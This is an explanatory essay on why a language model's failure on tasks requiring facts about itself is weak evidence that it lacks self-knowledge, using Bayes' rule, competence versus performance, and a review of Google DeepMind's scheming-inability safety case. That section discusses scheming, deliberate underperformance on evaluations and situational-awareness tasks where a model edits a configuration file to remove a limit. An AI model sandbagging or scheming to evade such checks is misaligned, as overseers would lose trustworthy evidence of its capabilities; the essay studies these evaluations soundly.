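# Misreading a language model's task failure as missing self-knowledge

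## Tasks that require a model to use a fact about itself

Some tests measure a language model's self-knowledge by setting a task that requires a fact about the model, such as which company made it. A model that fails may lack the fact, or it may have the fact but misread the instruction, decline to answer, or reply in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. All of these failures get the same score.

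Developers who mistake such a failure for ignorance may train the model on a fact it already has, or assume it can't do something that it can do under slightly different conditions. Researchers who make the same mistake will report inabilities that a better prompt would have removed. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) explains that users depend on a model's knowledge of its own limits when they decide how far to trust an answer.

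### Language models, training and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text one fragment at a time, computing how probable each possible next fragment is and picking one of the likely ones. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages of training. In pretraining, developers run the model over enormous amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and get a "base model" with a broad store of information. In post-training, they adapt the base model to a purpose, for instance by training it further on chosen examples or by rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones.

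A model can learn facts about itself in pretraining or post-training, but the two stages reward different things. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context* that pretraining rewards a model for predicting the next word in documents that people wrote, not for being accurate about itself. Post-training can directly reward accurate statements about the model, so a developer who wants a model to give its right name has good reason to teach it the name at that stage.

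A prompt is the text that a user or developer gives the model at the time of use. In few-shot prompting, the prompt includes worked examples before the question the model has to answer, which doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a chosen set of examples. This changes the weights, and the effect carries over into every later conversation.

Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, text in which they work through a problem before answering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until someone grinds it. A system without a trace answered "sugar cube", while a system with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before correctly answering "coffee bean".

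### Self-facts and self-knowledge

A self-fact is a fact about the model under test, such as its name, maker or abilities, what it wrote, or what it does not know. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests 18 models on several kinds of self-fact. In one task, the model answers a hard question and states, yes or no, whether it thinks it knows how to solve it. In another, the model chooses which of two ways of persuading someone is more practical for it: replying thoughtfully to messages or relying on charm, wit and beauty. In a third, it reads two pieces of text and picks the one it more likely wrote. Li and colleagues score the last two tasks by plain accuracy, so a wrong answer counts the same whatever caused it.

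Fine-tuning can create new facts about a model. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts earlier work in which researchers fine-tuned a model on insecure code. The model could then say that it writes insecure code, although nobody had trained it to describe itself.

Self-knowledge is information about itself that a model holds and can use under some reasonable conditions. Information in the weights that no reasonable prompt could bring into use does not count. A model that uses a fact about itself correctly in one reasonable setting has that self-knowledge even if it fails to use it in another, because a model can have an ability (competence) without showing it on every occasion (performance). *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) similarly described a model with high "situational awareness" as one that has knowledge of its own circumstances and can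 use it. The paper also noted that models at the time did not reliably apply what they knew about the world in every context.

A self-fact task is a task whose correct action depends on a self-fact that the prompt does not state.

### Asking for the fact and acting on it

A direct test of whether a model knows its maker is to ask, "Which company made you?" An indirect test is to give it a task in which the correct response depends on that fact. For example, a prompt could read, "If company X made you, reply in French; otherwise reply in English. How do I boil an egg?" If company X did make the model, the correct reply is instructions for boiling an egg, in French. The prompt does not state who made the model, and the question about eggs gives it no particular reason to mention its maker.

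A model could answer the direct question correctly by reproducing a sentence it saw many times in post-training, but the French-or-English task requires it to apply the fact to itself. Berglund and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt must take a daily medication. He knows the fact but does not look for the medicine, because he lacks the self-locating knowledge that he is Brad Pitt.

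Their experiments are a close precedent for the French-or-English task. They fine-tuned models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, including the statements that a company called Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin and that Pangolin answers in German. Then they asked how Latent's assistant would respond to an everyday question, without mentioning Pangolin or German. The best model averaged 9% across seven such chatbots, each with its own task. In an easier version, where the prompt named the chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model scored 2% without fine-tuning, at most 6% after training on one fixed sentence per chatbot, and 17% after training on many paraphrases of each sentence. With enough training data, even the smallest models could recall the descriptions almost perfectly when asked, yet still fail to act on them.

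These were early models working without reasoning traces, and the prompts asked about a named assistant rather than about "you", so the percentages are weak evidence about current models. The gap between reciting a fact and acting on it still applies to them.

Asking a model outright is not fully reliable either. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) asked 16 models about their identity through prompts that hid the question in a puzzle, a story or a picture. They expected the same models to answer a plain question well enough. Under the indirect prompts, models claimed a wrong identity in the first person in 0% to 82% of conversations, depending on the model. When hedged or third-person answers were included, the share reached 96% for the worst model. Some of these errors may reflect real confusion, since developers often train one model on another's outputs and the second model may absorb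 the first one's identity. Others may have occurred because the prompts invited the model to guess or play a role.

Sometimes a model does seem to lack the fact that a task requires. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) compared models with and without reasoning traces, queried through programming interfaces, and concluded that those without traces appeared to lack a clear recognition of their own identity. Four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, though none gave its exact model name. Whether a model seems to know what it is can therefore depend on which fact about itself the test requires.

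### Five steps from the fact to the mark

A model that holds the fact about its maker still has to get through five steps before the scorer marks the French-or-English task correct.

1. Understand the instruction. A model that treats the rule about French as background text will just explain how to boil an egg.
2. Retrieve the fact. The maker's name has to come into play during a reply about eggs.
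3. Combine the fact with the rule. The model has to get from "company X made me" to "this reply should be in French".
4. Choose to comply. Training or other instructions may weigh against doing what the prompt asks.
5. Answer in a form the scorer accepts. If the French instructions follow a long English explanation of why they are in French, a language-detection program may classify the whole reply as English.

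Suppose the scorer gives 1 for a reply in French and 0 for anything else. A model will typically give an ordinary English answer about eggs if it makes an error at the first, second or third step, or if it has no information about its maker. A refusal or a reply in two languages also gets 0, though a human reader would see the difference. The scoring can also mislead in the other direction. If another company made the model, English is correct, and a model that did not apply the rule at all would pass.

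Retrieval has been studied the most directly, though with facts about the world rather than facts about the model itself. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. An accuracy score doesn't distinguish these failures from facts the model never learned.

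Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, found the same kind of gap with single words. Given a definition of "unilateralism", one model answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When told that the word begins with "u", it answered correctly in all 20 attempts. This example was unusually clear, but across six models, giving the correct first letter of English words they had missed raised the success rate about 50 percentage points above that from simply trying again. The letter may have helped the models search for a fitting word rather than retrieve a stored one, and the experiment could not fully separate the two. In either case, the 21 failures were poor evidence that the model could not produce the word.

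There are examples for the other steps too. For combining, *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) used a game in which players must keep track of who knows what. Every model without a reasoning trace failed the condition that depended on what the model itself, as a player, could not have known. Some models with traces did as well as humans. For compliance, *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused a question about its own likely behavior on a safety benchmark when its reasoning was off, but answered it when reasoning was on. For scoring, Berglund and colleagues marked replies wrong if more than two thirds of the text was in capitals, even if the reply was in correct German, because capitals confused their language detector.

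Blandfort and Pawar drew up a more detailed chain for their own experiments and checked it against the stages survey researchers use to describe how a person answers a question: comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. They also show that a search for other explanations can leave missing self-knowledge as the best one. Twelve models predicted how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pushback. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had almost no correlation with their measured behavior (+0.04, where 1 would be perfect). Seeing the exact test questions, which removes most room for misunderstanding on the simpler tests, raised this to +0.24. But asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the models' behavior just as well (+0.28). The models' answers were stable when the researchers asked again,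 so noise does not explain the weak correlations. Blandfort and Pawar say they cannot fully rule out strategic misreporting, but the models seem to have been describing AI assistants in general, with little knowledge of their own habits.

A model may therefore fail the task for reasons other than ignorance. Elicitation may be weak, meaning that the prompt, examples, tools or training failed to bring out something the model can do. Framing, the way the prompt describes the task, may also change the reply, for example when the same rule is presented as a game or as an identity check. The model may make a format error by writing a correct answer in a form the scorer rejects. It may be distracted by other material in the prompt, such as a long document between the rule about French and the question about eggs. It may refuse the task, perhaps because post-training taught it not to discuss its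 origins. It may also have competing aims, as when the business running a chatbot has told it always to reply in English.

Modest error rates at each step compound quickly. Take a model that certainly holds the fact and always retrieves it, and suppose that it completes each of the other four steps 85% of the time, regardless of how the earlier steps went. Its chance of a correct mark is:

0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52

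If the steps are independent, a model that always retrieves the fact about itself but completes each of the other four steps only 85% of the time will fail about 48% of trials, despite having the self-knowledge the researchers wanted to measure. If retrieval also works only 85% of the time, the pass rate drops from about 52% to about 44%. To pass 90% of trials with perfect retrieval, the model would need to complete each of the other four steps about 97.4% of the time.

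The 85% is invented, and real steps are probably not independent. A model that follows instructions well will tend to get both the rule and the format right, which would push the pass rate above 52%. But a program that picked French or English at random would score 50%, and 100 trials are too few to reliably distinguish that from 52%. How much a 52% score should count against the model's self-knowledge depends on how often a model without the fact would also fail.

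## From failing a task to lacking the knowledge

The argument from a failed task to missing self-knowledge runs as follows:

1. The task requires the self-fact, so a model without it would fail.
2. A model that had the fact would pass.
3. The model failed.
4. Therefore, the model lacks the fact.

Suppose "pass" and "fail" refer to the scorer's mark, even when the scorer is mistaken. The recorded mark then establishes premise 3. The conclusion doesn't need premise 1, because if every model with the fact passes and this model didn't pass, it doesn't have the fact. Premise 1 holds in a well-made self-fact task, apart from lucky guesses, and matters more when a researcher wants to infer from a pass that a model has the fact.

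The argument therefore depends on premise 2. If that premise means that a model that knows the fact would always pass, it is false of almost any real test. A model that knows its maker can still fail the French-or-English task at any of the five steps between knowing the fact and receiving a mark. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single test result, whether a pass or a fail, does not prove whether a capacity is present. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report what AI systems can do, cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models often fail without examples or tools and then succeed when testers elicit the ability better. The audit argues that a claim about ability that leaves out the method of elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration.

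Premise 2 could be weakened to say that a model that knows the fact would *probably* pass. This is often true, but the conclusion then doesn't follow, even if we add "probably" to it too. Suppose that a model that knows its own name passes 90% of the time, and that a developer has trained this model on its name so thoroughly that there is a 99% chance it knows the name. If the model fails once, the most likely explanation is still that it knows its name and failed anyway. To calculate how likely ignorance is after a failure, we also need to know how often a model without the fact would fail and how likely ignorance was before the test.

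### Test sensitivity and Bayes' rule

Test sensitivity is the probability that a model which has the self-knowledge passes the test. Premise 2, taken strictly, implies a sensitivity of 100%. In practice it is lower, and the lower it is, the weaker the evidence from a failure that the model lacks the knowledge.

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, where 3 to 1 means a probability of 75%. For a failed task:

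odds of ignorance after the failure = odds before × P(fail | ignorant) ÷ P(fail | knows)

P(fail | ignorant) is the probability that a model without the fact fails. P(fail | knows) is the probability that a model with the fact fails, which is 1 minus the sensitivity. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a failure points to ignorance. A ratio of 1 means the failure is no evidence either way.

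Suppose a researcher initially thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack the knowledge, and a model that lacks it would fail the test 95% of the time. On a weak test, a model that has the knowledge would still fail 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.58, and one failure raises the probability that the model lacks the knowledge from 50% to about 61%. On a strong test, a model that has the knowledge would fail only 10% of the time, so the ratio is 9.5 and one failure raises the probability to about 90%.

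Counting gives the same result. If 100 ignorant models and 100 knowing ones take the weak test, on average 95 of the first group and 60 of the second will fail. Ignorant models account for 95 of those 155 failures, or 61%.

A pass on the weak test would be much more informative than a failure. Models with self-knowledge pass it 40% of the time and models without it 5% of the time, so a pass favors self-knowledge by 8 to 1 and raises its probability from 50% to about 89%. A hard test can therefore be good at confirming self-knowledge even when failing it is only weak evidence that self-knowledge is missing.

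The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. For the model with the well-drilled name, the odds of ignorance start at 1 to 99. A failure on the strong test multiplies them by 9.5, which raises the probability of ignorance to only about 9%.

How much a failure raises the probability of ignorance also depends on how an ignorant model behaves. In the French-or-English task, a model that guesses at random fails half the time. If a model that has the fact passes 52% of the time, as in the earlier example of imperfect steps, the ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.48, and a failure raises the probability of ignorance from 50% to only 51%. An ignorant model that always replies in English would fail every trial where French is correct. For those trials, the ratio would be about 2.1, and a failure would raise the probability from 50% to about 68%. Tasks with many possible answers largely avoid the problem of lucky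 guesses, because an ignorant model will seldom guess the right one.

Researchers rarely know a test's sensitivity exactly. They can get a partial estimate from a supplied-fact control, which puts the fact into the prompt and measures how often a model fails when it doesn't need to retrieve anything. Without an estimate, a researcher may not know whether the test is more like the weak one or the strong one. If the two seem equally likely, the chance that a model fails despite knowing the fact is the average of 60% and 10%, or 35%, and one failure raises the probability that the model doesn't know the fact to about 73%.

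### Repeated failures

Repeating a weak test can make up for its weakness. If a model fails five times and the failures are independent, the researcher multiplies the odds of ignorance by the ratio, 1.58, five times, which is about the same as multiplying them by 10. This raises the probability of ignorance from 50% to about 91%.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose post-training taught a model to refuse any question about its maker. It will refuse in all five trials. A researcher who has seen the first refusal learns almost nothing from the other four, because the model would have refused whether or not it knew the answer.

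The table shows how much this matters over five trials of the weak test. In every row, a model that has the knowledge fails any single trial 60% of the time. A model that lacks it has an independent 5% chance of passing each trial by luck, so it fails all five about 77% of the time.

| Why a knowing model fails | Chance that it fails all five | Probability of ignorance after five failures |
|---|---|---|
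| A separate cause each time | 8% | 91% |
| A 30% chance of refusing all five trials; otherwise separate causes | 31% | 71% |
| A 60% chance of refusing all five trials; no other cause | 60% | 56% |

In the bottom row, the five failures are slightly weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the single failure that gave 61%. A model that lacks the knowledge could still pass a trial by luck, so five failures in a row are slightly more likely from a model that refuses. If luck also carried over from trial to trial, the figure would stay at 61%.

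A shared cause also limits how much evidence repeated trials can provide. In the middle row, a model that has the knowledge has a 30% chance of failing all the trials, however many there are. The likelihood ratio therefore cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.30, and repeated failures can raise the probability of ignorance from 50% to at most about 77%.

Besides refusal, failed trials can share a confusing sentence in the prompt, an answer format or a faulty scoring program. Running one prompt a hundred times gives a precise estimate of how often the model fails that prompt, but it can't show whether the model lacks the knowledge or the prompt is at fault. A researcher may learn more from five trials with different wordings and formats.

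### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

A dispute over Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how these problems arise in practice. In 2025 the company published a safety case for the model, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend), partly because it lacked sufficient situational awareness. As evidence of this, the company cited the model's results on eleven tasks.

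Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which covers a later model, describes one of these tasks, called Max Tokens. The model works as an agent, taking a series of actions on a computer. A configuration file severely limits how much text the model can write at a time, but the assignment requires a longer output. To succeed, the model has to notice the limit and edit the file. Max Tokens is a self-fact task because the limit is a fact about the model as its developers set it up, though the task requires far more than replying about eggs in the right language.

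*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports what six outside reviewers found after examining the safety case part-time for three months. For each claim, they asked whether the results were more likely if the claim were true than if it were false, which is the logic of a likelihood ratio. They graded the evidence in words, from strong confirmation down to disconfirmation, and did not publish numerical estimates because the probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

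They judged the evidence on three questions:

- Proxy validity: are the tasks a reasonable stand-in for the ability?
- Benchmark performance: do the results robustly show that the model does badly on the tasks?
- Transfer: how far do bad results support the claim that the model lacks the ability that would matter in deployment?

Benchmark performance corresponds to premise 3, that the model failed, and the reviewers found moderate confirmation of it. Proxy validity and transfer bear mainly on premise 2. The reviewers found only weak confirmation that a model that fails these tasks lacks basic situational awareness. Overall, they found moderate confirmation of the narrow claim that current models do not reliably show the behaviors the tasks measure, but weak confirmation of the broad claim that the models lack the situational awareness relevant to deployment.

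One reason for the weak grade was that a model could have some situational awareness and still fail because it lacked persistence, skill with tools or problem-solving ability. In Max Tokens, for example, a model might notice the limit but give up after failing once to edit the file. It would get the same score as a model that never noticed the limit.

The tasks also left out much of the company's own definition of situational awareness, which had three components: knowing facts about language models and their deployment, using those facts to get something done, and seeking new information. The reviewers concluded that the tasks mostly measured whether a model would remove an obstacle. Most tasks also took place within a single session, so they could miss awareness that a model builds through stored memory or repeated interactions.

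*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) gives the standard names for these two faults. Construct irrelevance occurs when something other than the target ability affects the score, as tool skill does here. Construct underrepresentation occurs when the test leaves out part of that ability. Both weaken the inference from failure to ignorance. Construct irrelevance is hard to detect because an irrelevant factor can raise scores as well as lower them.

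The eleven tasks were also very similar. In nine of them, the model had to realize that it could not finish its work without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers estimated that the eleven tasks amounted to about three distinct tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that each task is as weak as the weak test above, with a ratio of 1.58, and that a model fails them all. Eleven independent failures would raise the probability of ignorance from 50% to more than 99%, while three would raise it to about 80%. If the eleven tasks amounted to only three distinct tests, a reader who counted every task separately would be far too confident.

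To counter the developer's own bias, the reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, and they held the evidence to the standard of a high-stakes decision. A less adversarial reader might have graded it more generously. But the criticisms that the tasks overlap and depend on tool skill apply whatever the standard, and they are more important for measuring self-knowledge.

Google DeepMind has checked for some of the other explanations for failure. In 2025 it ran the same eleven tasks on Gemini 3 Pro, using 50 attempts, and the model solved three. The company also sampled transcripts from its evaluations and looked for failures caused by the testing setup, with automated checks for 12 kinds of problem, including faulty tool calls and error messages from the environment. It looked for deliberate underperformance too and found no examples. With 50 attempts, bad luck is unlikely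 to explain the eight unsolved tasks, and the transcript checks make a broken test less likely. Neither rules out a lack of persistence or tool skill, which would hold the model back on every attempt.

One transcript shows why reading the model's reasoning can help. In a task with a faulty calculator, Gemini 3 Pro considered whether to follow the calculator's output or repair it, and reasoned that in such environments "you stick to the tool", since a later check might depend on the odd results. A model that leaves the calculator alone for this reason has noticed the fault but misjudged what the testers wanted. It would get the same score as a model that noticed nothing.

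The company also had an easier version of Max Tokens, in which the prompt told the model to edit the file, but it left that version out of its reported results. Comparing the two would have helped explain why a model failed. A model that can edit the file when told to but never does unprompted probably has trouble noticing the limit or working out what to do about it. If it fails both versions, it may just have trouble with files.

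The three solved tasks are a 2025 model's result and not a guide to current models. Google DeepMind has since published a newer assessment, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes a tracked capability level for stealth and situational awareness. How to interpret failures on tests like these therefore remains a practical question.

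### When a failure is good evidence

Failures can still be evidence of ignorance. On the strong test, a single failure raised the probability of ignorance from 50% to about 90%, and two independent failures would raise it to about 99%. A researcher who has shown that models with the fact nearly always pass has good reason to treat a failure as a sign that the model lacks it.

Demanding proof that the knowledge is absent would make the claim untestable. After any failure, someone can suppose that the model has the fact and that some untried prompt would bring it out. If that supposition makes failure as likely for a model that has the fact as for one that lacks it, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no number of failures is evidence either way. The same defense would work for any fact, including the serial numbers of the chips the model runs on, which nobody gave it.

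That defense has a limit, because information that no reasonable prompt brings into use doesn't count as self-knowledge. A researcher therefore doesn't have to try every possible prompt. If the model fails across a good range of reasonable wordings, formats and settings, either it lacks the self-knowledge or the range missed something important. The second becomes less plausible as the range grows.

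*Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a paper on arguments against attributing mental states to language models, reasonably argues that an isolated failure is rarely enough to rule out an ability we otherwise have good reason to attribute to a model. But the attribution survives only if some plausible explanation accounts for the failure better than the absence of the ability does. Pointing out that models are sometimes sensitive to wording isn't enough. If wording is the problem, a clearer prompt should raise the score, and if the model is refusing, its replies should contain refusals. When these predictions turn out to be false, it becomes more likely that the model lacks the knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tested predictions of this kind in their study of models predicting their own behavior.

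How certain someone needs to be depends on what they will do with the answer. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judged that tests at the time were generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. Suppose that wrongly declaring an ability absent would be 19 times as bad as wrongly declaring it present. To minimize expected harm, a developer should then treat the ability as absent only if the probability of absence is above 95%. Starting from even odds, and assuming an ignorant model fails 95% of the time, one failure raises the probability of absence above 95% only if a knowing model would fail less than 5% of the time. A single failure on the weak test, which gives a 61% probability of absence, may be enough for a developer deciding whether to spend an afternoon teaching a chatbot its own name.

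## Competence and performance in language models

Test sensitivity measures how often a model with the knowledge passes, but it doesn't explain why such a model sometimes fails. Linguists describe this kind of failure using a distinction Noam Chomsky made in 1965 between competence, what speakers know about their language, and performance, what they do with that knowledge on a particular occasion. Most English speakers lose track of "The rat the cat the dog chased bit ran away" because they run out of memory for unfinished clauses, even though they know every rule the sentence follows. An English speaker who has never studied Mandarin also fails to understand a Mandarin sentence, but because they lack the knowledge.

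Firestone argued in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that researchers should distinguish competence from performance when they compare people with machines, as psychologists already did with infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them staged scenes, the babies looked longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers tried teaching sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax, so the vocal tract can't have been the only obstacle.

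Firestone recommends testing machines under human limits, testing people under machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. In one example, image-recognition programs had to choose from a fixed list of labels, with no option such as "gray bars on a swirl", and they confidently labeled patterns of visual noise as familiar things such as a crossword puzzle. The results looked like proof that the programs don't see as people do, but when Firestone and a colleague made people choose from such labels too, they agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.

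### Task demands

A task demand is anything a test requires besides the ability it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank (2024) note in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* that developmental psychologists use the term without a precise definition. A child may have to understand the question, remember several pieces of information or hold back a tempting response. Infants of six to nine months look toward an object when they hear its name, so a test that required them to say the name would miss what they understand.

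Removing a demand is different from making a test easier. Larger numbers make the arithmetic in a problem harder, whereas putting the same sum into a story about apples adds a demand on reading without changing the arithmetic. In the French-or-English task, writing French is a demand, and a model that knows its maker could fail only because it writes poor French.

Hu and Frank asked whether task demands impair the performance of weaker language models more than stronger ones, just as they affect younger children more than older ones. They tested 13 base models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. In each of four domains, they compared a higher-demand and a lower-demand test of the same ability.

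| Domain | Example | Higher-demand test | Lower-demand test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | Continue a pattern in a grid of digits | The model writes the missing digits | Researchers compare the probabilities of several listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | A chair and a coat cost $13 in total, and the chair costs $10 more. What does the coat cost? | The model writes the answer | Researchers compare the probabilities of the right answer, $1.50, and the tempting one, $3 |
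| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | The prompt asks which word comes next, and researchers read the probability of the right word | Researchers read the word's probability straight after the passage |
| Grammar | "That chair" or "that chairs"? | The prompt asks which of two sentences is more grammatical | Researchers compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

Models generally did better on the lower-demand tests, and the gap between the two versions tended to shrink as models grew. The effect of size on the gap was statistically significant for analogies (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning, where larger models did no better overall because they strongly favored the tempting answer. In the Pythia family, however, the gap stayed roughly flat as models grew. Hu and Frank suspect this is because Pythia had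 about a tenth as much training data.

They found a similar pattern in a single model, OLMo 7B, which they tested at ten points during its training. On both analogies and word prediction, the lower-demand test detected the ability earlier.

These were base models from 2024 or earlier, and Hu and Frank used only one wording for each prompted question, so the size of the gaps is weak evidence about current models. But a test's sensitivity still depends on the model taking it, so a test that detects an ability in a large model can miss the same ability in a small one. Suppose a developer gives the French-or-English task to two models from one family and only the larger one passes. The larger model may have more self-knowledge, or it may just be better at following a conditional instruction.

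### Reading probabilities instead of asking

Hu and Levy (2023) showed in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* that a model's answers to questions about language can understate what it has learned. A researcher can read off the probabilities that the model gives to "are" and "is" after the opening "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the opening in a prompt and ask which word is likely to come next. If the model reported its predictions perfectly, both methods would give the same probabilities.

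Hu and Levy ran four experiments on three Flan-T5 models and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 generation. The models predicted the last word of a sentence, chose between endings such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview", judged whether a single sentence was good English, and picked the better of two sentences. With a few exceptions, measuring the models' probabilities directly gave better results than prompting them with questions. The two methods agreed less as the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompted question isn't conclusive evidence that the model lacks the relevant linguistic knowledge.

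Later work has limited how far this result extends. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or made a vehicle. They scored each possible answer both by the probability that the model would write it and by the probability that the model would say "True" when shown the answer and asked whether it was correct. The second score ranked right answers above wrong ones more reliably for every model and every type of question. For facts, then, asking a model whether an answer is correct can reveal more than measuring how likely the model is to write it. One likely reason is that the probability of writing an answer also depends on how common its wording is.

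Researchers often can't get a model's token probabilities. Hu and Levy left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for them. OpenAI also restricted access to another model's probabilities two days before a conference accepted their paper.

### Katzir's objection

In *Why Large Language Models Are Poor Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, the linguist Katzir (2023) argues that language models have no gap between competence and performance. The paper is a reply to a claim that such models are good theories of human language. People who misread a sentence with nested clauses often get it right on a slower second reading, which shows that they already had the knowledge. Katzir gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, a nested sentence about a mouse, a cat and a dog. It called the sentence nonsensical, and did so again when told to think a bit longer. Katzir concludes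 that a model's answers show exactly what it knows, so any failure is a failure of competence. By this reasoning, a model that fails the French-or-English task because the rule confuses it has flawed knowledge and no hidden competence.

According to Hu and Levy, the argument against distinguishing competence from performance in language models is that a model with fixed weights always computes the same probabilities for the same prompt, so nothing like a noisy room can stop it from using what it knows. They reply that the probabilities a model gives to plain sentences can contain information that the model fails to use when answering a question about those sentences. They suggest that, if the distinction applies to models, competence is the information in those probabilities and performance is the response to prompts. They add that errors sometimes disappear when the prompt includes examples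 or the model writes out its reasoning first.

Katzir also points out that a likely word isn't always a correct one, which is a problem for locating competence in probabilities. After a phrase about a little duck that met some horses, ChatGPT preferred the common but ungrammatical "are" to the correct but surprising "destroys". Comparing two nearly identical sentences, as Hu and Levy often did, reduces this problem for grammar, but it is harder to avoid with facts about the model itself. A model may give a high probability to one company's name after "The company that made me is" because chatbots name that company as their maker in many transcripts in its training data. The probability would then reflect what chatbots usually say, and the answer would be right only if the model happened to come from that company.

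In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) define competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success "under fair testing conditions". In an earlier draft, they wrote "ideal conditions". The new wording excludes tests that a model passes by luck, for instance because the right answers happen to be very common words.

Researchers describe two obstacles inside the model, besides task demands. One is too little computation. They ran an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it produces a word, and gave it a sentence in which someone putting glow sticks in jars needed larger jars because something was too big. The model favored "jars" as the thing that was too big after a few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, with the same weights and prompt. The other obstacle is interference between processes. A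 small network learning modular addition (clock arithmetic) can develop a general method and still score badly until further training removes the answers it memorized earlier.

Katzir's claim that extra time doesn't help a language model hasn't held up, though a narrower version still holds. Models don't get tired or nervous, so anyone who attributes a model's failure to performance rather than competence has to find the obstacle in the prompt, the amount of computation or some other process in the network.

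Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of overlooking such obstacles "auxiliary oversight" and treat it as a form of anthropocentric bias, which means judging models by human standards without justification. They observe that researchers tend to distrust good scores but accept bad ones. They also describe "mechanistic chauvinism", the refusal to credit a model with an ability because it works differently from a human mind. A model may know its maker only because developers trained it on the name, but people also know where they were born only because someone told them, so this is no reason to deny that the model has self-knowledge.

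A factor counts as auxiliary only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. Independence can be hard to judge. The ability to write French is clearly separate from knowing one's maker, but the ability to connect "company X made me" with a rule about company X is less clearly so, because self-knowledge has to be usable. A model that fails to apply one convoluted rule may still know its maker. If it can't apply even simple rules about company X, it is doubtful that it knows more than the sentence "company X made me".

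### Decodable, recognizable and usable information

Information is decodable if a separate program, called a probe, can extract it from the numbers a model computes as it runs. It is recognizable if the model can pick the right answer from a set of options. It is usable if the model can supply the information when needed and act on it. A probe might detect a trace of the maker's name in a model that still picks the wrong company from a list. Another model might choose correctly from the list but never use the name in a task that requires it.

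Gekhman and colleagues measured how much better a probe identifies correct answers than methods based on a model's outputs. For each question, they collected about 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then counted how often each method ranked a right answer above a wrong one. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best output-based method, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

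One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The table gives the scores for six answers from Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
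| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Ranking the answers by the model's probability of writing them puts the right answer first in three pairs. The prompted check does so in five, and the probe in all eight. The model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. For about 7% of all questions, the probe ranked a correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced a correct answer.

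The researchers trained the probe on other questions, so it can't simply have memorized these answers. The model itself may still not use the information the probe reads. Millière and Rathkopf warn that researchers can decode features that contribute little to what a network does. Gekhman and colleagues also used the probe to choose among the answers each model had written. This raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, but the higher score measures the model and the probe together.

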